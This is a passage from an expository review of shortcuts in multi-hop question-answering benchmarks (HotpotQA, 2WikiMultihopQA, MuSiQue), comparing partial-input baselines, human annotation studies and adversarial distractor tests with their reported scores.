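The comparison favours 2WikiMultihopQA because its development and test sets contain only questions that the kind of model being tested had already failed to answer. HotpotQA's questions were instead filtered with a recurrent network that was not limited to a single paragraph.

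An F1 of 55.9 is surprisingly high given that selection. The model used for the selection averaged 86.7 over the full collection. If "solved" meant a perfect answer, that model must have averaged about 32 on the fifth of the questions it failed, all from partial credit. A newly trained model of the same kind scored some 24 points higher on those questions. Which questions such a model fails evidently varies a good deal from one training run to the next, so the filter removed many questions with shortcuts but also left many in.

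### All three benchmarks side by side

Trivedi and colleagues ran the same tests on all three benchmarks in 2021. They trained every model on about 20,000 questions per benchmark, the size of MuSiQue's training set, so that the larger benchmarks had no advantage. They tested the one-paragraph and context-only models from their work on MuSiQue's construction, as well as a question-only model, which gets no paragraphs. They also had the same crowd workers answer 125 questions from each benchmark, shuffled together.

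| Score (F1) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph only, answer | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Question only, answer | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Context only, answer | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Context only, finding the gold paragraphs | 67.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Best model with the whole input, answer | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Crowd workers, answer | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Gap between workers and best model | 9.6 | 3.4 | 28.2 |

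The one-paragraph model, which couldn't combine paragraphs, got 87% of the best model's score on HotpotQA, 75% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 64% on MuSiQue. MuSiQue has the fewest shortcuts by this measure, though it still has some.

The question-only scores owe a lot to guessing. Comparisons make up about 46% of 2WikiMultihopQA's development set, and nearly all of them have two possible answers, both of which the question reveals. Tossing a coin on these alone would earn about 23 points, most of the 27.0. MuSiQue has no such questions. (The question-only model was BART, a pretrained language model, so it may also have remembered some answers.)

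The context-only result for 2WikiMultihopQA is the oddest in the table. Without the question, the model found the gold paragraphs almost perfectly and got half the points for the answer. The benchmark's construction may explain this. In a chain question, the first gold paragraph has to mention the subject of the second, as the paragraph on *La La Land* mentions Summit Entertainment. The distractors were chosen because they share words with the question, and they don't have to mention each other. A model can therefore look for two paragraphs where one mentions the subject of the other. Then it only has to guess what a template would ask about them, which is usually a date, place or family relation. Ho and colleagues (2023) found that the evidence is often in the first sentence, which makes guessing easier.

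MuSiQue's 0.0 for finding the gold paragraphs reflects its single pool of gold and distractor paragraphs.

#### The gap between people and models

A large gap between people and models suggests that a benchmark still has something to teach, provided that people can do the task. MuSiQue's gap is about three times HotpotQA's and eight times that of 2WikiMultihopQA. (The text of the paper gives about 27, 10 and 5 points, which doesn't quite match its own table.)

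With 125 questions per benchmark, each human score could easily be off by six points in either direction. The difference between HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA is therefore uncertain, but MuSiQue's lead is too large to be explained by sampling error.

The human scores in the table also look lower than the 91.40 that Yang and colleagues reported for HotpotQA, because that figure used the best match among several workers' answers, while the table uses the most common answer of three. Scored by the best match, Trivedi and colleagues' workers reached 91.8 on HotpotQA, 89.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 88.6 on MuSiQue. People find the three benchmarks about equally hard, so the gap between human and model scores varies mainly because model scores vary across the benchmarks.

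The best models found the gold paragraphs about as well as people did on the two older benchmarks, scoring 94.6 against people's 92.5 on HotpotQA and 99.0 against 99.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA. On MuSiQue they scored almost 15 points lower than people.

### Is 2WikiMultihopQA harder or easier than HotpotQA?

Ho and colleagues concluded in 2020 from a recurrent network's scores that 2WikiMultihopQA was harder than HotpotQA. A year later, the Longformer that Trivedi and colleagues trained on all of 2WikiMultihopQA reached 87.7 on that dataset, the best result published until then, and only 78.4 on HotpotQA, though both findings can be right.

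| Model | Training questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, Ho and colleagues | full set | 58.54 | 40.95 |
| Recurrent network, Trivedi and colleagues | 20,000 | 51.0 | 52.7 |
| Longformer | 20,000 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Longformer | full set | 78.4 | 87.7 |

The recurrent network scored low because of the comparison questions, where the filter had kept those for which the obvious guess is wrong. A version of the network scored about 60 on 2WikiMultihopQA's chain questions, the same as on HotpotQA's bridge questions.

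The Longformer's score of 87.7 is too high for it to have guessed on the comparison questions. Even if it had answered every chain question correctly, guessing at random on the comparisons would have given it only about 77. It must have averaged at least 73 on the comparisons, so it either compared the two values or learned some pattern in the templates that the single-paragraph model had missed.

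The amount of training data accounts for the rest. When trained on 20,000 questions from each benchmark, the Longformer scored the same on both. The full 2WikiMultihopQA training set is more than eight times as large, and training on it raised the score by 14.8 points. The full HotpotQA set is four and a half times as large, and training on it raised the score by 5.5 points. Extra examples probably also help more on 2WikiMultihopQA because its questions come from a limited set of templates, so the model sees each pattern many times, while HotpotQA's crowd workers varied their phrasing.

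The second row of the table shows that a single baseline can be misleading. Trivedi and colleagues' recurrent network beat Ho and colleagues' by almost 12 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, despite using a fraction of the training data. It was a better implementation, scoring 64.0 when trained on the full HotpotQA training set, compared with the original 58.3.

The score of 87.7 is also above the crowd workers' 83.2, so people's small lead on 2WikiMultihopQA disappears when the model gets all the training data. By 2021, scores were too high for the benchmark to distinguish good systems well, at least when it supplied the paragraphs.

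### A shortcut that exists and a shortcut that a model uses

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a model that sees only part of the input scores poorly on it. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made three copies of each example, one per label, and replaced the first sentence with the label. A model that read only the second sentence could do no better than chance, but a model that read both could get every example right by copying the label from the first.

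Something similar happens in real data. When a model that had been given only the second sentence was also given the last noun of the first, it solved 15% of the examples that had looked hard, although the noun doesn't help a person. Feng and colleagues also mention SWAG, a benchmark whose creators had removed the examples their limited models could answer. BERT soon solved it easily when given the complete examples.

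Restricted models also score low on MuSiQue partly because Trivedi and colleagues filtered out questions that a model could answer with the earlier step hidden. A one-paragraph model can't detect a pattern that involves two paragraphs, such as the links that probably let models identify 2WikiMultihopQA's gold paragraphs. MuSiQue's score of 32.0 therefore rules out some shortcuts but not all.

A high score from a model that sees only part of the input shows that the data contains a shortcut, but not that a model trained on complete examples relies on it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took inference examples that a model had answered correctly from partial input, usually just one of the sentences. They rewrote the part that this model had not seen in 600 of these examples so that the right label changed. A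 model trained on complete examples usually predicted the new label, with an accuracy between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of change. Its accuracy was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to "follows".

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, explain that a model that sees only part of the input is a different model from one that sees all of it, so testing the first can't show what the second relies on. They tested full-input models directly by swapping one part of an example for the same part of another and checking whether the answer changed. Across ten datasets, whether a model ignored the swap depended mainly on the data. GPT-3 became less sensitive to the swap as more worked examples were added to its prompt, even though its accuracy improved. None of the datasets was a multi-hop benchmark,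 but the distinction between partial-input and full-input models applies equally to HotpotQA.

In *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) tested BERT on HotpotQA's non-comparison questions. They trained one copy on only the gold paragraph that contains the answer and another on both gold paragraphs, in the order of the reasoning chain. F1 rose from 77.86 to 79.15 with both paragraphs, so the first step of the chain seemed to add almost nothing.

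However, the copy that saw only one paragraph was given the right one. The main use of the first hop is to find that paragraph among ten, and Wang and colleagues had already done this for the model. The small gain therefore suggests only that the first paragraph matters little once the second has been found. Models may still need it in the ordinary test. A different way of matching the question and the two paragraphs raised BERT's score to 80.77, so the first paragraph could help slightly more than it had helped the standard model.

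Testing whether a strong model takes a shortcut requires changing what that same model reads and checking its answers. When Jiang and Bansal altered HotpotQA's paragraphs to block word matching, the scores of strong baselines fell.

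## Human readers and hand classification of the questions

Testing a model that reads only one paragraph can show that a HotpotQA question has a shortcut, but not what the shortcut is. Several teams tried to find out by having people answer questions with part of the text missing, or by reading the questions themselves and noting what each requires.

### Answering with a gold paragraph missing

Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions from HotpotQA's development set to graduate students in natural language processing. One group saw the usual ten paragraphs. Another group saw only the eight distractors and the gold paragraph containing the answer. On a question like the Lomako one, the second group would have had the bonobo paragraph but not the one linking bonobos to the reserve.

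The students had an F1 of 87.37 with ten paragraphs and 82.06 with nine, keeping 94% of their score without the text for the first hop. They had to find the second paragraph among the distractors themselves, unlike the BERT model that Wang and colleagues tested. In 2026, Tao and colleagues found that three current language models also kept about five in six of their correct HotpotQA answers when the evidence for one hop was removed.

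With 200 questions, the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 points. Different people answered in the two conditions, so one group may have been better, and some students may have known answers without reading. For example, a reader who remembers that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* can answer a question about "the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer" without the paragraph on the film.

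### Four kinds of bridge question

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, reading each one together with its ten paragraphs.

| Kind | Share | What the example asks for | Can one hop be enough? | With all of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs two hops | 27% | the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology | no, the distractors mention several universities | still needs two |
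| Weak distractors | 35% | the government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer | yes, only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a position | may need two |
| Redundant conditions | 26% | the industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, who founded Kaiser Ventures | yes, Kaiser Ventures had only one founder | still needs one |
| Single-hop wording | 8% | the release date of an album by the band Poison | yes, one sentence contains everything | still needs one |

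The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. In total, 69 of the 100 questions allowed a one-hop answer.

Only the weak-distractor questions, which include the Lomako question, depend on the other eight paragraphs. Wikipedia has articles on many actresses who held a government position, so in the open-domain setting a reader would have to find out who played Corliss Archer. If all the weak-distractor questions became harder in this way, 62% of bridge questions would need two hops, but 34% still would not.

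A larger collection can also add shortcuts. Mavi and colleagues give the example of a question about who was US president in the year World War II began. A text that describes Roosevelt as president at the start of the war answers it in one step. Jiang and Bansal found no distractor in HotpotQA that contained all the evidence, because a Wikipedia article on one subject rarely goes into detail about another.

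The 27% is hard to reconcile with the students' scores. If they had failed every question that needs two hops, they would have lost about 24 points instead of 5. Min and colleagues point out that a reader could guess among the two or three universities in the Hefferline question, but they didn't test this. With guessing alone, the students would still have lost 12 to 16 points, so they probably also used other clues or knew some of the answers.

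### Matching words to a sentence

Jiang and Bansal read 50 bridge questions from the development set and found that in 26 of them a reader can skip the first hop by matching words from the question to a sentence that contains the answer. One question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. The reader is meant to learn from Warrier's paragraph that the company is Tata Consultancy Services, and then that its headquarters are in Mumbai. But no distractor mentions a headquarters, so a reader can find the answer by searching for that word, without reading about Warrier.

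*A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* (Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues, 2020) discusses a HotpotQA question that asks for the 2010 population of a city 2.1 miles southwest of Marietta Air Force Station. A reader is meant to identify the city as Smyrna, Georgia, and then look up its population. However, "2010" occurs in only one sentence of the supplied text, and that sentence gives the answer, 51,271. A reader can therefore find the answer by matching the year, without identifying the city.

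These questions overlap with the kinds that Min and colleagues found. The Warrier question also has weak distractors, so the two counts can't be added together.

In 2023, Ho and colleagues tried to count word-matching shortcuts automatically. Their program takes the five words on each side of the answer and drops common words such as "the". It reports a shortcut if at least two of the remaining words, and at least 65% of them, also occur in the question. They chose these thresholds using 40 questions they had labelled by hand.

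The program found the shortcut in 151 of 715 bridge questions (21%) from a small HotpotQA sample, compared with the 52% Jiang and Bansal reported. It probably misses many cases. In the Smyrna example, "2010" is more than five words away from the answer, and only "city" and "population" match among the nearby words, which is well under 65%.

For 2WikiMultihopQA, Ho and colleagues report only 56 cases among 5,791 bridge questions, or 1%. But the development set has 6,785 compositional and inference questions, and 5,791 is the number of comparison questions. They may have run the program on the wrong group or printed the wrong total. The 1% is therefore weak evidence that 2WikiMultihopQA's chains lack this shortcut, although template questions would plausibly share fewer words with the text.

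### Comparison questions

For comparison questions, Min and colleagues used a program instead of reading them. It identifies the two entities, looks for words such as "later" or "taller", and assigns the question to one of ten operations. The operation puts the question in one of the three groups on which Min and colleagues tested their one-paragraph model:

- Questions that compare numbers or dates always need both paragraphs (45% of comparison questions).
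- Questions about whether both entities have a property, or whether they share the same one, may need both (36%).
- Questions about which entity has a property, or what the two have in common, need only one (17%).

*HOP, UNION, GENERATE* (2023), a paper on a model that learns to choose paragraphs without labelled evidence, includes examples of both kinds of question in the last group. They come from a manual reading of questions for which the model had correctly selected only one paragraph. One was "Who is also an actor, Luis Llosa or Ron Howard?", which Howard's paragraph settles by calling him an actor. Another asked which country Watertown International Airport and Blue Grass Airport are in. The Watertown paragraph names the United States, and the wording of the question implies that the other airport is there too.

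The program's rules misclassify some questions. They put "Are Cardinal Health and Kansas City Southern located in the same state?" in the middle group, but a reader who knows only one company's state can't answer it. Yang and colleagues introduced questions of this form for that reason. The rules also make questions about what two entities have in common look easier to answer from one paragraph than they are. If one paragraph calls a person an actor and a director, the reader needs the other paragraph to know which occupation they share. The 36% and 17% are therefore approximate, even though the program sorted almost every comparison question in the development set.

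Jiang and Bansal left comparison questions out of their study because they thought a reader always needs both articles to answer them. They noted that Wikipedia rarely states that one person is a year older than another. But a reader can answer the question about Llosa and Howard without such a sentence.

### Why HotpotQA's authors found only 6%

Yang and colleagues judged that 6% of HotpotQA questions could be answered from one of the two gold paragraphs. Min and colleagues found that 69% of bridge questions could be answered from one paragraph. Together with the 17% of comparison questions that need only one paragraph, this comes to about 59% of the development set, about ten times the share Yang and colleagues reported.

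Part of the gap arises because Yang and colleagues didn't consider the distractors. By their standard, the Lomako question needs two hops, but Min and colleagues count it as answerable in one.

| Who judged | Sample | Answerable in one hop | Range allowing for sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 100 questions of all types | 6% | 2–13% |
| Min and colleagues, with the distractors | 100 bridge questions | 69% | 59–78% |
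| Min and colleagues, whatever the distractors | the same 100 | 34% | 25–44% |
| Jiang and Bansal, word matching only | 50 bridge questions | 52% | 37–66% |

But the distractors don't explain the whole difference. The 34% of bridge questions with redundant conditions or single-hop wording make up about 27% of the development set, and they need only one hop whatever the distractors are. Sampling error can't explain the difference between 27% and 6% either.

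The two teams probably disagreed about when a question needs both paragraphs. Yang and colleagues counted a question as multi-hop if the answer had to meet conditions from both. Min and colleagues also required that a reader could not find the answer while ignoring one of the conditions. The question about Kaiser Ventures has two conditions, but one is redundant, so it is multi-hop only by the first standard. The second standard is more useful for interpreting a score, because a system gets full marks whether or not it checks the redundant condition.

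Another study, by Schlegel and colleagues, suggests how much such judgements can vary. One author labelled 50 questions from each of six datasets, and another relabelled a fifth of them. Measured against the first author's labels, the second author's had an F1 of 0.82, which they considered satisfactory for such a complex scheme. Only about ten of the HotpotQA questions had a second reader.

For *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, human annotators labelled the reasoning in models' answers to questions from all three benchmarks. They agreed poorly while "hop" had no fixed definition. Agreement improved substantially after the researchers required each hop to use a new document and stopped counting repeated mentions within the same document. The annotators labelled answers rather than questions, but anyone deciding whether a question needs two hops also has to define a hop.

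### Intersection questions

Mavi and colleagues interpret the 26% of questions with redundant conditions as intersection questions in which one condition already identifies the answer. (They present the shares as covering all of HotpotQA, though Min and colleagues sorted only bridge questions.) This interpretation fits the hand counts by Yang and colleagues and by Min, Zhong and colleagues, in which intersections make up 21% and 26% of the questions that aren't comparisons. But Min and colleagues didn't record which of their 100 questions were intersections, so the match may be a coincidence.

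Not every intersection question has a redundant condition, because a condition is redundant only if the other one is specific enough to identify the answer. Only one person founded Kaiser Ventures, so the shipbuilding nickname adds nothing. "The Cobra" probably identifies Dave Parker among the ten paragraphs because the distractors are weak. Wikipedia also has an article on the boxer Carl Froch, who has the same nickname, so the question's other condition becomes useful when searching all of Wikipedia. A question about which actor appeared in two films would usually require both cast lists. These are individual examples, and none of the studies above measured how often each case occurs.

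Mavi and colleagues also cite Das and colleagues, who found that in 1,184 of the bridge questions in the development set (20%), both gold paragraphs contain the answer and a reader needs only one of them. Many of these are probably intersection questions, since both of their paragraphs describe the answer, while the answer to a chain question usually appears only in the last paragraph.

### The four types of 2WikiMultihopQA

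The students and researchers in these studies read HotpotQA questions. There is no comparable hand count for 2WikiMultihopQA, so what follows is inferred from its templates and examples.

| Type | Likely shortcut among ten paragraphs | With all of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | only one paragraph contains the kind of fact the question asks for | mostly disappears |
| Inference | a shared surname points to the right relative | becomes weaker |
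| Comparison | one very early or late date suggests the answer | remains |
| Bridge-comparison | a yes/no answer may not depend on who directed which film | becomes weaker |

Redundant conditions should be rare in 2WikiMultihopQA's chains. A template describes the answer through a single path, such as the founder of the company that distributed *La La Land*, so readers have no second description to ignore. The program's checks also remove many questions that can be answered from one paragraph. For example, Ho and colleagues dropped a rule that inferred nationality from the country of a person's birthplace, because most paragraphs about people already state their nationality.

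Weak distractors are harder to rule out as a source of shortcuts. A reader asked why the founder of Versus died could look for the only paragraph that describes a killing. This is less likely to work when the distractors have the same entity type as the gold paragraphs, but a paragraph about another person may not give a cause of death. A reader asked for the grandchild of Dambar Shah could pick Rudra Shah because of the surname, without checking whose son Krishna Shah was.

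Ho and colleagues used Min and colleagues' categories to decide which comparison templates to drop. They still kept questions about whether two directors come from the same country, which Min and colleagues' program would put in the "may need both" group. This was reasonable, since the answer depends on both countries. But dropping templates can't prevent guesses based on a single early date, such as the guess about Virginia Woolf.

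Bridge-comparison questions take four lookups, but a reader can answer some of them without connecting the lookups. One example is whether the directors of *FAQ: Frequently Asked Questions* and *The Big Money* are from the same country. The directors are Carlos Atanes, who is Spanish, and John Paddy Carstairs, who was British. A reader who finds the two directors' paragraphs can answer "no" without knowing who made which film. To say which film has the older director, the reader would have to match each director to a film.

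## Tests that change the distractors or extend the question

Adding a paragraph about another renamed animal would remove the shortcut in the Lomako question without changing the right answer. Several teams have built tests that add text like this, which fits the shortcut but not the whole question, and check whether the model's answer changes. A model that uses both hops should keep its answer.

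### AddDoc: a fake copy of the answer paragraph

Jiang and Bansal wrote a program, AddDoc, that makes the added text from the gold paragraph containing the answer. In the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father, that is the paragraph on Peter Schmeichel, and the answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper". The program takes four steps:

1. It makes up a wrong answer by changing one word. To replace "Goalkeeper", it looks through the ten nearest words in GloVe, a table that places words with similar uses close together, and picks "Defender". If none of the ten will do, it takes a random answer from another question.
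2. It copies the paragraph on Peter Schmeichel and writes "World's Best Defender" wherever the real answer stood.
3. It replaces the title, "Peter Schmeichel", with a random title from the development set, also inside the text. If the title of the other gold paragraph, "Kasper Schmeichel", occurs in the copy, it replaces that too.
4. It adds a genuine paragraph from another question that contains the new title.

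Without step 3, the copy would describe Peter Schmeichel as the World's Best Defender. Peter is Kasper's father, so the question would have two correct answers, and a model that followed both hops could give either. With another name, the copy still contains "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", but it describes someone who isn't Kasper's father. The bridge entity is usually the title of one of the gold paragraphs, so swapping titles is normally enough to break the chain from the question to the false answer.

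Step 4 guards against a new shortcut. A random title would appear in only one paragraph, so a model trained on such examples could learn to ignore paragraphs whose title appears nowhere else. Each added paragraph replaces a distractor, so four fakes and their four companions would replace all eight original distractors.

The fake paragraphs can read oddly. For the question about Sachin Warrier's employer, the fake paragraph describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", an Indian IT company headquartered in "Delhi, Maharashtra", although Delhi isn't in Maharashtra.

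Jiang and Bansal tested two recurrent networks, one close to the original HotpotQA baseline and the other a two-hop model. The two-hop model reads the question in two steps, weights different words at each step, and is trained to find the bridge entity after the first. They trained each network with and without the task of marking supporting facts, both on the usual data and on data that included fakes. The scores are exact match.

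| Model | Usual training, usual questions | Usual training, with fakes | Trained on fakes, usual questions | Trained on fakes, with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Baseline, also marks evidence | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop model | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop model, also marks evidence | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

The baseline lost almost 16 points. AddDoc doesn't change comparison questions, which are a fifth of the set, so the loss on bridge questions must have been about 20 points. The two-hop model scored higher throughout but still lost 13 points, so an architecture designed for two hops didn't stop it from using the shortcut. Training the baseline to mark evidence cut its loss to 9 points, probably because it then had to find the first paragraph as well.

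AddDoc can't remove the shortcut from every question. One question asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and the paragraph on *The Babadook* names Kent, identifies the film as her debut and lists the producers. No added paragraph can make a second paragraph necessary without contradicting that one. Jiang and Bansal advise question writers to keep the last step vague. A distractor about someone else's position can also match "What government position", whereas the last step of the Schmeichel question points to one sentence.

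### Distractors that fooled a one-paragraph model

Min and colleagues used real Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors instead of fake ones. For each question, they fetched the 50 paragraphs that best matched its words, as HotpotQA's makers had done, and used their one-paragraph BERT to select the eight that looked most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than 10% of these had been among the original distractors. In a stricter version, they first limited the 50 candidates to paragraphs about the same type of entity as the gold ones. They then chose distractors for the training questions in the same way and retrained the model on them.

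| Distractors in the test | F1, trained on original distractors | F1, trained on new distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Chosen by the model | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Chosen by the model, same entity type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The fall from 67.08 to 46.84 is partly explained by the use of the model itself to select the paragraphs most likely to mislead it. The recovery to 60.10 is more informative, because this model reads each paragraph separately and retraining can't have taught it to combine two. It must have learned other clues within single paragraphs that separate the gold ones from the new distractors. Paragraphs that fooled the same model are likely to have something in common, which a retrained model can learn to recognise. Retraining also lowered the model's score on the original distractors by 8 points, which suggests that it had swapped some of its old clues for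 new ones.

The pool of candidates was probably too narrow as well, since a word-matching search for the Lomako question returns mostly nature reserves. Min and colleagues also suspect the search method. They found that matching entity types made little difference once the model had trained on type-matched distractors. This casts doubt on 2WikiMultihopQA's distractors, which Ho and colleagues also chose by entity type.

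AddDoc's baseline recovered from 26.67 to 37.65 after training on fakes. This is harder to interpret, because that model reads all the paragraphs and could have learned to use both hops or to spot fakes. Jiang and Bansal ruled out unmatched titles as the clue by showing that models trained without the companion paragraphs of step 4 did just as well when the test included them. Other clues remained available, such as a company name that doesn't suit its description. When the test used eight fakes instead of four, the retrained baseline fell again, to 34.14.

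### False chains for large language models

Large language models usually answer benchmark questions from a few examples in the prompt, without training on the benchmark, so they have less opportunity to learn a dataset's quirks. AddDoc does not seem to affect them. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) tested three models on 2,000 AddDoc examples. F1 went from 50.3 to 51.7 for Llama-2-13B and from 53.9 to 54.6 for Llama-2-70B, and stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral-8x7B.

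Their explanation is that an AddDoc paragraph contains a fake answer, but nothing in the context leads from the question to it. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) had already developed a more targeted attack in *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*. They wrote the reasoning out as a chain and altered one hop to produce a distracting sentence. Bhuiya and colleagues built a complete second chain that leads to a wrong answer.

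One of their HotpotQA questions asks how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. The method starts with two sub-questions that people wrote for an earlier study, which ask for the arena and its capacity. A program changes one detail in the first, turning "home games" into "playoff games". GPT-4 then writes two paragraphs that fit the altered sub-questions. One puts the playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the other gives that arena 4,500 seats. The genuine paragraphs lead to the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which seats 3,677. The two false paragraphs replace two distractors, so the question still comes with ten paragraphs.

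The correct answer depends on the word "home" in the question. This distinction is arguably too fine here, because a team also plays some playoff games at home.

| Model | F1, original questions | F1, with false paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 |

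GPT-3.5 lost 20.6 points with two false paragraphs and 35.4 points, or 45% of its score, with four. GPT-4 lost 14 points with four, although it had written the paragraphs itself.

Current models do much better. Tao and colleagues tested three models from 2026 on a sample of 300 of these questions, each with two false paragraphs in place. The models answered 87.8% correctly on average, compared with 81.2% on a sample of ordinary HotpotQA questions. The samples contain different questions, so the false chains may still have some effect, but a large one is unlikely.

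### False chains on MuSiQue

Two later datasets add false chains to MuSiQue, whose sub-questions make it easy to see where a chain could branch off. Julien Serbanescu and three co-authors published one of them, *FalseCoTQA*, in 2025 and describe its false chains as "knowledge-grounded". It is still difficult for current models. The three models that Tao and colleagues tested averaged 63.8% on a sample of 300 questions, against 87.4% on ordinary MuSiQue questions. The two sets of questions differ, so the false chains may account for only part of the gap.

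Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, changed the true chain as well. They used a language model to replace every answer along the chain with an invented one and rewrite the gold paragraphs to match, leaving the question unchanged. If the question asks who succeeded the first President of Namibia, the text might name a fictional president and a fictional successor. The language model then wrote one false chain for each hop. One might start from the country's first prime minister instead of its president, and another might go from the right president to his deputy instead of his successor. The false answers are of the same type as the true ones, so a model can't find the right answer just by looking for a person's name.

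Yun and colleagues tested ten models on the finished dataset, and none scored above 45 in exact match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 54.86 on MuSiQue to 40.25, and GPT-4o fell from 47.66 to 39.59. The team also measured the effect of each change separately for two models.

| Text supplied | Qwen2.5-7B, EM | Gemini 2.5 Pro, EM |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold paragraphs only | 34.96 | 59.08 |
| Gold paragraphs with invented facts | 24.77 | 50.86 |
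| Invented facts and false chains | 19.30 | 47.74 |
| No text | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Around two thirds of Qwen's loss and nearly three quarters of Gemini's came from the invented facts, before any false chains were added. (The paper's main results give Gemini 44.27 on the finished dataset instead of 47.74, which would make the loss from the false chains about twice as large.) Yun and colleagues attribute the first drop to models finding it difficult to set aside remembered facts. The models also could no longer rely on memory for questions whose real answers they knew, and the language model that rewrote the text may have made mistakes. A human score on the rewritten questions would help to separate these explanations.

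REALHOP, Tao and colleagues' own rebuild of MuSiQue, shows the opposite pattern. The invented names lower the scores of three current models by about 2 points, and the competing chains lower them by about 10.

Scores on *CRiT-QA* also fall as questions require more hops. GPT-4o's F1 is 52.78 on two-hop questions and 36.53 on four-hop ones. But a four-hop question comes with four false chains and a two-hop question with only two, so the drop could come from the extra hops, the extra false text, or both. Yun and colleagues warn that paragraphs written by a language model may have stylistic quirks that a model could use as a new shortcut.

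### MoreHopQA: a step after the last hop

Another approach extends the question instead of changing the distractors. *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) takes two-hop questions from all three benchmarks and adds a step of arithmetic, common sense or symbol handling, such as counting letters, so that a model cannot copy the answer from the text. For example, "What is the date of birth of the father of Louis XIV?" has the answer September 27, 1601, which is in the paragraph on Louis XIII. The new question asks for the date three weeks later, October 18, 1601, which is in neither of the question's two paragraphs.

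They selected 114 questions from HotpotQA, 314 from 2WikiMultihopQA and 34 from MuSiQue, and combined them with 97 templates to produce 4,487 new questions. MuSiQue contributed so few because many of its questions had more than one acceptable answer. Ten annotators checked 1,408 of the new questions and corrected 408. The final dataset has 1,118 questions, and 663 of them have a number as the answer.

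On a sample of 150 questions, people who saw only the gold paragraphs averaged 84.3 in exact match. GPT-4 Turbo reached 73.3 at best, also on 150 questions, and Llama-3-70B reached 59.2. The extra step lowered GPT-4's score by up to 26 points compared with the original two-hop questions, and Mistral-7B's by up to 54. These models are from 2024, and the gap between people and the best models has probably closed since.

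Extending a question doesn't block the shortcuts in its original part. A reader who picks 1601 because only one paragraph gives a suitable birth date can still add three weeks to it. The lower scores therefore come at least partly from the added arithmetic and letter counting. GPT-4 failed at the added step in 8.0% of the questions. In another 28.7%, it answered the original two-hop question correctly but got at least one of its two sub-questions wrong, which Schnitzler and colleagues count as shortcut reasoning.

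### Blocked shortcuts or added noise

A model's score can fall on altered questions even if it never used a shortcut. The new text may contradict the gold paragraphs, or be so similar to them that even a model following the right chain makes more mistakes. Tao and colleagues object that this kind of noise makes a benchmark harder without making it a better test of whether a model uses every hop.

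Contradictions seem to be rare. Jiang and Bansal found none in 50 AddDoc examples, so the true share is probably below 7%. Bhuiya and colleagues checked 232 of their 679 examples and discarded 13 with contradictory paragraphs, all from the group in which the program had changed an ordinary word rather than a name. In a small user study, people had no difficulty finding the right answer among real and false paragraphs. The false paragraphs were slightly shorter than the real ones, averaging 81 words against 96, so longer text didn't cause the models' errors.

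When the AddDoc baseline switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its new answer overlapped with a fake paragraph in 96.3% of cases. This suggests that the model was picking up answers from the fake paragraphs, since confusion alone should have produced many wrong answers from elsewhere. The figure is somewhat inflated because the model sometimes selected text spanning several paragraphs.

The evidence is less clear for large language models. Bhuiya and colleagues compared false paragraphs that form a chain with unconnected false paragraphs taken from different chains.

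| Model | F1 lost, connected false paragraphs | F1 lost, unconnected false paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 17.6 | 23.3 |

Unconnected paragraphs did much less harm than a complete false chain only for Llama-2-13B. For the other models, most or all of the loss remained, which suggests that they were not going wrong mainly by following the false chain from start to finish. An unconnected paragraph can block a shortcut by offering a rival answer in words close to the question's, but it can also confuse the model. Adding equally similar paragraphs that contain no rival answer would help separate the two effects.

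A stable score is no more conclusive than a falling one. Bhuiya and colleagues point out that a model may pass because the added text doesn't target the shortcut it uses. AddDoc left the Llama models' scores unchanged, but false chains cut them by 12 to 15 points.

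## Tests that remove a needed paragraph

Removing a gold paragraph gives a clearer result than adding false ones, which may confuse the model. If a question needs every hop, a model should fail to answer it when the paragraph for one hop is missing. If the model still answers correctly, it didn't need that paragraph.

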